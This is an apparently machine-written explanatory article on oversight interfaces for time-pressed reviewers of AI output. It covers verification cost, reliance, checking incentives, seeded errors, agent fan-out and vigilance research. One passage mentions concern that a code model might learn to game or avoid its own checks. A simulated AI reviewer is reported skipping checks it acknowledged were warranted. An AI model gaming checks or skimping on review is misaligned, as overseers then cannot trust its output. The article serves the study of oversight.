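# Designing AI Oversight Interfaces for Reviewers with Limited Time and Attention

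## Why human review of AI is limited by effort

Human oversight of AI means monitoring what an AI system produces and stepping in when something is wrong. An oversight interface is what people use to do this, such as a list of claims with sources, a proposed code change, or a box asking permission to delete a file. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production had similar jobs for decades before language models existed, but the volume of material to review is newer, because a person can now request far more text and code than they can read.

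In an ordinary case, an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps) searches the literature and returns a report with 40 factual claims, and the person who asked for it has ten minutes to check them. That leaves 15 seconds per claim, enough to read a sentence and perhaps click its citation, but not to open the cited paper, find the passage and decide whether it supports the sentence. If doing so takes two minutes per claim, which is quick, checking all 40 would take 80 minutes, and the reviewer has time for only five.

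Now suppose four of the 40 are wrong. If the reviewer picks five claims at random and judges each correctly, they will find half an error on average. There is a 57% chance they find none.

These assumptions are generous. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that a typical report from one such research tool carried about 74 to 78 in-text citations. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that a report may hold hundreds of claims and that a single hard claim can take hours to verify. The study gave specialists a sample of 40 claims to check from each report.

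Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this arithmetic in general form as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, the coverage ratio C/(V × L) falls below one, and reviewers must either skip some items or review each less thoroughly. Here the ratio is 10/80, or one eighth. Naito also points out that an overloaded review process can look like evidence that the AI is doing well, because the organisation learns only from the errors it finds. If a share p of the items is wrong and the reviewer detects a share d of the errors, the reviewer finds V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). In the example, that is half an error found and three and a half missed, on average.

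More accurate AI helps less than one might hope if people respond by ordering more output. A single report with a 10% error rate contains four wrong claims, while ten reports with a 2% error rate contain eight, and the reviewer still has ten minutes to check them all. Hiring also has limits. In Naito's model, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years if the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat. That calculation is about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit, whereas a team that orders its own reports can also reduce the load by ordering fewer.

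Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2015). Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, highlights Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office bought faster printers, apparently without considering whether officials could read the extra dispatches.

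Simon's test for an information system was whether it takes in more information than it puts out. An agent that reads 200 papers and returns two pages passes only to the extent that the reader can rely on those pages without reopening the papers, and a reviewer still has to find out whether that is possible. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) similarly observes that systems that ground their answers in retrieved documents can easily find many plausible sources, but someone still has to read and cross-check them.

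### Why people ask for review at all

One reason reviewers' effort matters is that developers use people's judgments of AI output to adjust the models, so careless judgments do harm beyond the case being reviewed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, worry about a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly and training then favours output that is easy to skim.

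Another reason is that agents take actions that can be hard to undo, such as editing files, moving money and sending data to other systems, so many products ask the user first. Users approve one prompt after another and gradually stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Even so, 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems in a survey by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), depended mainly on human evaluation.

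The first paragraph of Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design and build "high-risk" AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

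Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, since a reviewer who understands the bias still has 15 seconds per claim. The article sets no minimum time per item and no share of errors that overseers must catch. But it also requires suitable interface tools for effective oversight, and a regulator could use that requirement if it chose to read "effectively" strictly.

Nobody has to comply with the high-risk rules yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly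 afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The reviewer's task

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reduce oversight to two activities, monitoring and intervening, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A *reviewer*, then, is the person who checks an AI system's output or actions and can accept, reject or correct them. Someone who reads the 40 claims but cannot change or withhold the report is not a reviewer in this sense.

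The reviewer's *effort budget* is the time and attention they can spend on checking in a given period, which is ten minutes in the example. Attention matters because a reviewer can check less in ten minutes after a long day of approvals than in ten minutes in the morning. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models such a budget and shows that a tight one can make careful checking infeasible, so that a worker who is poor at verification accepts the AI's work unchecked, even if they aren't lazy.

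*Verification cost* is the time and mental work needed to find out whether one claim or action is right. We assumed above that this takes two minutes per claim. Naito divides the work into three steps. The reviewer first works out what kind of statement they are reading, since a reported measurement and a speculation call for different standards. They then judge the statement by that standard and act on the result, such as by writing a correction. A screen that marks which sentences are the agent's own inferences reduces some of the work in the first step, but the reviewer still has to do all of the judging.

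The *error rate* is the share of items the reviewer sees that the AI got wrong. It was 10% in the agent's report, but filtering the items changes it. Suppose an automated checker goes through the 40 claims and flags six, three of which are wrong. A reviewer who looks only at the flagged claims faces an error rate of 50%.

The same checker has a *catch rate*, the share of real errors that it detects, of three out of four, or 75%. Its *precision*, the share of its warnings that point to a real error, is three out of six, or 50%. Neither measure is very useful alone. A second checker might catch the same three errors but also flag 18 true claims. Its catch rate would still be 75%, but its precision would be 14%, and the reviewer would have 21 claims to look at.

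Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling signals from noise, puts the two sides together. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of wrong statements that the checker flags (the catch rate again) and F the share of true statements that it flags by mistake. Sensitivity is then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

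where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The first checker has H = 0.75 and F = 3/36, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. The second has F = 18/36 and a d′ of about 0.7. It is simply more suspicious, and a test that counted only caught errors would reward it for that.

AI systems can also state how sure they are. *Calibration* is how closely their stated confidence matches how often their claims are true. If a well-calibrated agent marks 20 claims as 90% certain, about 18 of them should be true. Good calibration makes *confidence routing* possible, which means letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and sending the rest to people. For example, the agent might add 30 claims directly to the final document and send the ten it doubts to the reviewer. This fails when false claims are among the confident ones, because nobody checks them.

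Most of these arrangements are meant to achieve *complementary performance*, where a human-AI team does better than either would alone. If the agent gets 90% of claims right and the reviewer working alone would get 85%, the team has to beat 90%. A score between 85% and 90% would show only that the AI helped the person. Gaube and colleagues treat complementary performance as the most demanding form of effective oversight, harder than taking over when the system fails or spotting its errors.

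Reviewers of an agent's work have more to check than the final answer. The *trace* is the record of steps, reasoning and actions that an agent shows to its user, such as the searches it ran and the files it opened. It is long and arrives fast, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that the reasoning in it may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. A trace is also little help in finding *silent errors*, which cause no visible failure. For example, when an agent cites a real paper for a finding the paper does not contain, the link still works and the sentence still reads well.

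Silent errors make catch rates hard to measure, because nobody knows how many there were. Researchers can get around this with *seeded errors*, which are known errors added on purpose to see whether reviewers catch them. Huang and colleagues altered sentences from real reports to make them false, then hid them, along with some claims known to be true, among the claims their specialists had to judge. The hidden claims made up a quarter of all items, and four in five of them were false. About a fifth of what the specialists saw was therefore deliberately false, before counting any of the AI's own mistakes, and a catch rate measured with errors that frequent may not hold where they are rarer.

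### Overreliance and underreliance

The reviewer has to choose without knowing whether the AI is right, which gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Good output goes through | Underreliance: a true claim gets deleted |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance: a false claim stays in | The reviewer catches an error |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is a state of mind. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses this distinction, since someone who distrusts the agent may still accept its report to save time. An overall accuracy score can also hide the difference between over-reliance and under-reliance, because a reviewer who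 accepts all 40 claims unread is 90% right without having exercised any judgment.

The table leaves out what the reviewer would have done alone. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines *overreliance* more strictly, as going along with the AI when its answer is worse than the user's own would have been. By this definition, a reviewer who accepts wrong AI output over-relies only if they would have done better without it. If they would have made the same mistake unaided, the error still gets through, but reliance on the AI did not cause it. *Underreliance* still means rejecting or ignoring correct output, as when a doctor dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis.

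To measure the strict version, a researcher needs the person's own answer before they see the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. Ordinary review rarely leaves such a record because reviewers don't write down their own answers before opening the agent's report. The comparison also depends on how much time the reviewer would have had without the agent. They would have had no report after ten minutes, but might have written a better one in a week. Review logs can therefore usually fill in only the simple table, and only for items where someone later establishes the truth.

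### What an interface can change

An interface can help reviewers use their limited time better, most simply by changing which items they see. On average, five random checks found half an error, while checking five of the six claims flagged by the first automated checker would find two and a half. But a reviewer who checks only flagged claims will miss the fourth wrong claim, which had no flag, however careful they are.

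It can also change how long each check takes. If the screen shows the cited passage next to the claim and a check takes 30 seconds instead of two minutes, the reviewer gets through 20 random claims and finds two errors on average, without any flagging. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) even requires that verification be less burdensome than uncritical acceptance. Taken literally, that is impossible, since accepting takes one click. It makes sense if the burden of accepting includes the harm from missed errors, but a reviewer in a hurry may not feel that burden.

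Finally, it can change how likely a check is to reveal an error that is there. The example so far has assumed that checks catch every error, but real checks miss some. A passage that the agent selected may seem to support a claim only because the screen leaves out the next sentence, which contains a caveat. If the 30-second check exposes one wrong claim in four, the 20 quick checks find half an error on average, the same as the five slow ones. A design that makes checking faster can therefore let the reviewer check half the report without catching any more errors than before.

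These quantities affect one another. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers become more selective as their time becomes scarcer, and they examine more drafts when review is more effective or an escaped error does more harm. Formulas for the value of a check use the same quantities. Designers have little control over how much harm an escaped error does, although a screen can show which claims a decision depends on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists the ways in which including a person in a workflow can be useless: they see too little, arrive too late, cannot check the work with reasonable effort, or lack the power to stop anything. Better design can help with the first three, but the reviewer's authority is up to their employer.

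## What models of costly checking predict

A check takes time whether or not it turns anything up. It pays off only when the item is wrong, the check exposes the error and the error would have done harm. Let p be the chance that the item is wrong, d the chance that a check finds an error that is there, L the loss that finding it avoids, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

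p × d × L > c.

Loss and cost need the same unit, and minutes will do. Suppose a wrong figure costs ten hours of work once other people have relied on it, so L is 600, while a check takes five minutes and finds nine errors in ten. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the error rate below which checking stops paying:

p* = c ÷ (d × L) = 5 ÷ (0.9 × 600) ≈ 0.9%.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the same error wasted only 30 minutes, p* would be about 19%, and checking a report with a 10% error rate would not be worth five minutes per claim. The rule also assumes that the reviewer never rejects a true claim by mistake. If that can happen, the expected loss from it should be added to the right-hand side.

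### Spending a fixed budget

When time is short, a check can pass this test and still not be worth making. For example, a reviewer might have three minutes, three claims to check and a catch rate of 0.9.

| Claim | Chance of error | Loss | Time to check | Expected loss avoided | Avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 18 | 3.6 |
| B | 20% | 30 | 1 minute | 5.4 | 5.4 |
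| C | 10% | 200 | 2 minutes | 18 | 9 |

Each check is worth more than the time it takes, but checking A takes longer than the three minutes available. The reviewer does best by checking B and C, which avoids an expected loss of 23.4.

If the interface quotes the evidence for A next to the claim and cuts the time needed to check it to one minute, the best choice becomes A and C, which avoids 36, even though A is still the claim least likely to be wrong. A screen that sorted claims by their chance of error would put B first in both cases, although an error in B does the least harm.

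The gain depends on how often the quoted evidence exposes errors. A one-minute check of A beats a check of B only if it catches more than 27% of errors. In the earlier example, a short excerpt exposed 25% of wrong claims, so checking A would fall just short.

Ranking claims by loss avoided per minute gives the right answer here, but it can fail when a single check takes up much of the available time. If B were absent and checking a claim D took three minutes and avoided a loss of 20, the ranking would put C first and leave a minute unused, even though checking D alone would avoid more loss. This hardly matters when there are many short checks.

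Few reviewers have such numbers to hand. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, estimate something similar from past data. In their setting an AI scores every aspect of an item, such as the novelty and clarity of a scientific paper, and people can score only a few. If the final decision is a weighted sum of the scores, the value of asking a person about one aspect is proportional to

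(weight of the aspect)² × (variance in the human score that the AI's scores leave unexplained).

Multiplying the squared weight by the squared leftover standard deviation gives 0.01 for an aspect with a weight of 0.5 and a leftover standard deviation of 0.2. It gives 0.0036 for an aspect with a weight of 0.1 and a leftover standard deviation of 0.6. The person should score the first aspect, even though the AI predicts the second less accurately.

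On about 3,400 papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, this approach predicted average review scores about as well as full human input did, using 20–30% of that input. A language model extracted the human scores from existing reviews, so nobody questioned reviewers for this test, and the target was the overall score from the same reviewers. The result suggests that the approach can reproduce reviewers' verdicts with much less of their input, but the test didn't check whether those verdicts were right.

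*Epistemic Throughput* adds a stage of cheap screening. A reader glances at K records and studies the B most promising ones carefully, and only a fraction p of the records would teach them anything. Among the records they study, the share that is informative can reach roughly

p + 0.59 × √(J × K ÷ B),

where J measures, in bits, how much a glance reveals about whether a record is informative. If p is 10%, J is a feeble 0.01 bits and the reader studies five of 40 records, the share can rise from 10% to about 27%. With 160 records to choose from, it can reach 43%. Quadrupling the pool doubles the boost, so even a poor screen helps when there is plenty to screen.

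When the reader can study only a tiny part of the pool, large gains require a few records whose scores are far above the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the benefit of a larger pool grows only logarithmically. The model also assumes that nobody writes records to fool the screen. It measures benefit by what the reader learns, so records they never study do no harm. That measure suits someone searching the literature better than someone who has to answer for all 40 claims in a report.

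### Which warnings to show

An automated checker can direct the reviewer's attention, but every warning it raises costs time too. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs an AI code reviewer that comments on proposed changes to software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that its comments should maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

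The first term is the benefit of a true warning. The second is the cost of finding out whether the warning is true, which the developer pays either way. The last is the further damage from a false one, such as a needless change to working code. Write S, V and F for these three amounts and π for the chance that the warning is correct. The warning is worth showing when πS − V − (1 − π)F is above zero, which means

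π > (V + F) ÷ (S + F).

If a true warning saves 60 minutes, checking any warning takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10, the break-even precision is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. The two checkers compared earlier caught the same three errors, but the one with 50% precision saves 120 minutes overall, while the one with 14% precision loses 105.

Warnings about minor problems must be much more certain to be worth showing. A warning that would save only ten minutes needs a precision of 75%, and one that would save four minutes is never worth showing, because verifying it takes five. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar point about style comments, which can be correct and still have negative value. The threshold applies to each warning separately, so a checker with an overall precision of 50% may still produce a group of warnings that aren't worth showing.

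The OpenAI team put precision ahead of catch rate because people bypass noisy tools, which then catch nothing. The formula accounts for this only if F includes lost trust, which is hard to measure in minutes. When OpenAI uses checkers to train its models, no developer has to read each warning, and the team accepts over-sensitive checkers. This fits the formula, since V and F are then much smaller.

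### How many agents one person can supervise

Someone who runs several agents at once has to divide their attention between them. Robotics researchers have a measure for this called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from how long a robot can work unattended and how much effort it then needs. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write the formula as

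fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. If a coding agent works for 20 minutes and its output then takes four minutes to review, one person can manage 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 agents.

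Longer independent runs don't necessarily increase fan-out. An agent that works for an hour but returns a change that takes 15 minutes to review has a fan-out of five. Olsen and Goodrich make the same point about a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run unattended for longer, but writing the orders could take more effort than the longer run saves.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor is always available when needed. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the denominator. In the coding example, an average wait of four minutes would cut the fan-out from six to 3.5. They tested the revised formula with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones, and found that including waiting time reduced predicted capacity by 36–67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even in the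 most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Estimates of neglect time can be wrong as well. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run alone, and got figures much larger than actual use supported, partly because users did not trust the robots and stepped in early. They also note that interaction time should grow with the number of robots, since the user has to work out which one needs help and recall what it was doing. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long the supervisor thinks it can, and finds that the two most common older models overestimate fan-out. With AI agents, supervisors seem at least as likely to step in too late as too early, because an agent that has made a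 silent error still appears to be working normally.

### Why a sensible reviewer may skip the check

The calculations so far concern what a reviewer should do. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use similar trade-offs to explain what people actually do. They treat overreliance as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one, whereas many researchers had attributed it to mental biases such as anchoring on the AI's answer. People can do the task themselves, verify the AI's answer, or simply accept it, and they tend to choose whichever option gives the most benefit for the effort.

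This account suggests why explanations often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In one reading test, checking the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question, so people had no new reason to check. The account predicts that explanations help more as the task gets harder, provided the explanation stays easy to check. It also predicts less overreliance when explanations are easier to understand or when a right answer earns more. Maze experiments with 731 participants support these predictions.

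The framework is loose enough to fit a lot of behavior, because perceived effort and reward differ from person to person. It also leaves out trust and the satisfaction of doing a job well. Still, it suggests asking whether an explanation makes a wrong answer quicker to spot, which many don't.

A reviewer's incentives may also differ from their employer's. In the first example, an escaped error caused a loss of 600 minutes, and checking saved time on average when the error rate was above 0.9%. By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who bears only a tenth of that loss would stop checking when the error rate fell below about 9%.

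*Delegation and Verification Under AI* presents a formal model of this conflict. A worker decides how much of a task to hand to the AI and how thoroughly to check the result, weighing the chance of success against their own effort. Under the model's assumptions, extra checking finds fewer and fewer additional errors and takes more and more effort, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The employer sees the outcome but does not control how the worker produces it.

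With the paper's illustrative settings, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. For a worker of medium speed, doing the task by hand is worth 2 to the worker and 6.75 to the employer. If that worker is bad at verification, their best option is to delegate everything and check nothing, which is worth 3.1 to them and 4.9 to the employer. An equally fast worker who is very good at verification would also delegate, but would catch about three quarters of the AI's errors, which is worth 4.7 to them and 9.7 to the employer. The same tool therefore makes the first worker less valuable to the employer and the second more valuable, even though both choose the best option for themselves.

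The model also predicts sudden changes in how much workers delegate. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work they delegate, so the best share is either none or all of it. A small improvement in the AI can switch a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. An employer who expects oversight to weaken gradually may miss the switch.

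### Why better AI makes vigilance more expensive

Paying reviewers for accuracy works badly as a remedy when the AI is nearly always right. If a reviewer gets a bonus for each correct item, checking raises their chance of the bonus by p × d, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least c ÷ (p × d). With a five-minute check and a catch rate of 0.9, the bonus has to equal 56 minutes' pay at an error rate of 10%, 278 minutes' at 2% and 556 minutes' at 1%. The employer would also pay it on almost every item, since almost every item is right without a check. At an error rate of 2% and a loss of 600 minutes' pay per missed error, the check avoids an expected loss of 10.8 minutes' pay, so no employer would pay a bonus of 278 minutes' pay for it.

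Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p as the AI's error rate p falls. Better bonus schemes can slow this growth, but for a risk-neutral worker the payment still grows at least in proportion to log(1/p), which has no upper limit. Random spot checks of ordinary output don't solve the problem, because they still reward a reviewer who approved everything unread.

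The proof assumes that pay cannot drop below zero. Without that limit, a fine of 278 minutes' pay for each escaped error would give the same incentive as the bonus. The employer would rarely have to collect the fine, but few people would take a reviewing job on those terms.

Yin and colleagues propose seeded errors instead. The employer plants them in a small, random share of items and pays a bonus whenever the reviewer corrects one. The incentive then depends on how common the seeded errors are, however rare the AI's own mistakes become. In the example, if 5% of items carry seeded errors, a bonus of 111 minutes' pay is enough. The employer pays it on about one item in 22, which averages five minutes' pay per item, the same as the cost of the check. This works only if reviewers cannot tell seeded errors from real ones. Altered output may look artificial, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing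 mistakes that the AI made in the past and people corrected.

Firms may also delay adopting better AI, do without oversight and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model with a similar result, in which workers "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI usually decides, and a firm may hold back investment in reliability. Deliberately using worse AI seems a poor way to keep people attentive if seeded errors can do it. The Wharton summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look.

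### A test with simulated reviewers

How long a check should last is a separate question from whether to make one. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up the error. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. The best checking time is then

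t* = κ × ln(p ÷ p†), with p† = κ ÷ (L − R),

where R is the time needed to repair an error once the reviewer has found it. Below p†, the best checking time is zero. With κ = 5, L = 600 and R = 10, p† is about 0.85%, close to the threshold from the simpler rule.

In this model, the reviewer should search for about 12 minutes when the error rate is 10% and about four minutes when it is 2%. In both cases, 0.85% of the items still contain an error afterwards. Better AI therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the errors left in the final work, until the AI is so good that checking stops altogether. Making errors quicker to find does reduce them, and an interface that halved κ would halve the share of errors that escape.

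The model also estimates the time lost to misplaced trust. A reviewer who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per item if the true error rate is above 8.5%, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the errors they miss are counted. A reviewer who is too suspicious by the same factor loses only seven minutes. The model predicts that over-trust makes work faster and worse whatever the shape of the search curve, but the exact figures depend on that shape and on the assumption that each item contains at most one error.

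Lijo tested parts of this using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The model checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from companies' quarterly filings and at most one planted error. It could look up one line of a filing at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs (27 ÷ 600) contained an error.

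When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of these reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. It switched from none to all nine between error rates of 2% and 5%, whereas the search model had predicted a gradual change. Partial checks did have some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the errors in other trials.

In the most informative comparison, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but the model reviewer's instructions put the error rate at 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and missed nine of the 12 wrong drafts. When its instructions gave the true rate, it caught all 12. Based on the minutes the instructions assigned to checks and errors, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. Adding an instruction to treat such error rates as unverified barely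 helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified but still checked nothing.

Every reviewer that looked at a line exposing the error corrected it, so all of the loss came from reviewers not looking at such a line. That may not carry over to people, who can look at an error and miss it. The study used only one model, whose instructions stated its costs, and it may simply have calculated how much to check. The study also could not test errors that arose naturally, because the AI that wrote the drafts made none of its own in 140 briefs. Since nine lookups always found the error, the study could not test the prediction that a constant share of errors escapes detection.

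### What the models leave out

All these calculations need p, and reviewers rarely know it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that whether a more capable AI improves a team's results depends partly on how workers misjudge what the AI can do. Measuring p takes a lot of checking. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

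However, a team can learn which tasks are hard for the AI while checking its work. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies teams that use human answers to correct an AI's estimates across many tasks. If the team knew how hard each task was for the AI, it should collect answers in proportion to √(importance × difficulty ÷ cost), so a task that is four times as difficult gets twice as many. The paper's method starts without knowing the difficulties and collects each new answer for the task where, on an optimistic estimate, it would help most. Compared with spreading the answers evenly, the method reached the same accuracy with up to 22.7% fewer answers on synthetic data and at most 4.5% fewer on a real survey with 68 questions. These savings rely on many answers to the same question, whereas most claims in a report appear once.

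A second checker adds less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose two checkers each catch 75% of errors. Together they catch 94% if their misses are independent, but still only 75% if they miss the same errors. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so some overlap seems likely. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but have no clean way to measure this. When errors in the claims themselves are correlated, a check can be more valuable than the basic rule implies. If claims A, B and C all rest on the same misread table, opening that table once could expose all three errors.

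Finally, the estimate of p may come from the AI under review. In the three-claim example with A's check cut to one minute, if the agent reports that A has a 0.2% chance of being wrong instead of 2%, the check appears to avoid only 1.8, and the reviewer goes back to checking B and C. Ordinary overconfidence is enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Checking a few claims at random, whatever risk the agent assigns them, gives the reviewer evidence that the agent did not supply. But confirming that claims marked 0.2% are wrong that rarely would take about 1,500 checks with no errors. One reviewer with ten minutes cannot do that, though an organisation that pools random checks from many reports might.

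## Human factors experiments on rare failures and automation

The models of costly checking treat d, the chance that a check exposes an error, as a fixed number. In experiments where people watch for rare events, d falls over time and as the events become rarer. Most of these experiments measure attention more than judgment, because they used clock hands, letters or X-ray images, where someone who looks straight at a target usually recognises it.

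### Detection over a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay kept missing German submarines. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his results in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth devised. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface, one step per second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements.

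The National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a two-hour session in which accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. In many later studies, performance stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15 minutes.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message urging participants to try harder also helped, although waiting for the call had worsened their performance overall. Telling them to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes, about a tenth of the watch, greatly reduced the decline.

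Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling signals from noise, which would lower d′, or they may set a stricter threshold, wanting stronger evidence before they report anything. Experiments in the 1960s supported both explanations. Klein and Feltmate raise a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while. During such a lapse they make neither correct reports nor false ones, so the statistics resemble a mixture of lower d′ and a stricter threshold. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews a recent study that found all three changes, and later ones using the same method that found only stricter thresholds and lapses.

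### Rare targets in visual search

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. They asked people to look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people stop searching and answer "absent" sooner, and they need more evidence before they call something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the evidence threshold, of about 1.8 standard deviations, but no reliable change in sensitivity. Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller,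 since the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

A shift in the threshold for flagging claims can do a lot of damage even if sensitivity stays the same. The first automated checker in the earlier example caught 75% of errors and flagged 8.3% of true claims, for a d′ of about 2.1. A human reviewer with the same d′ who became more reluctant to flag claims, and flagged only 1% of true ones, would catch just 39% of errors. If ten of 1,000 claims were wrong, this reviewer would miss about six of them instead of 2.5, but would wrongly flag ten true claims instead of 83. Flagging less is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, because total mistakes would fall from 85 to 16. But if a missed error wastes ten hours and a false flag wastes five minutes, flagging less roughly doubles the time lost.

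Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A review screen that shows a green tick after each correct acceptance might have the same effect.

Some misses may come from pressing the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 participants look for tools among other objects and let half of the participants reverse their previous answer by pressing a key.

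| Share of targets missed | 50% of pictures have a target | 10% | 1–2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues (2005) | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |

People who could correct themselves often did, so they had apparently noticed the target but had already pressed "absent". Each group had only ten people, and they answered in under three seconds on average.

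Another explanation is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people 1,420 searches each and, after a quarter of the searches, asked whether their mind had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The evidence is correlational because the experiment varied how common targets were but not how much people's minds wandered.

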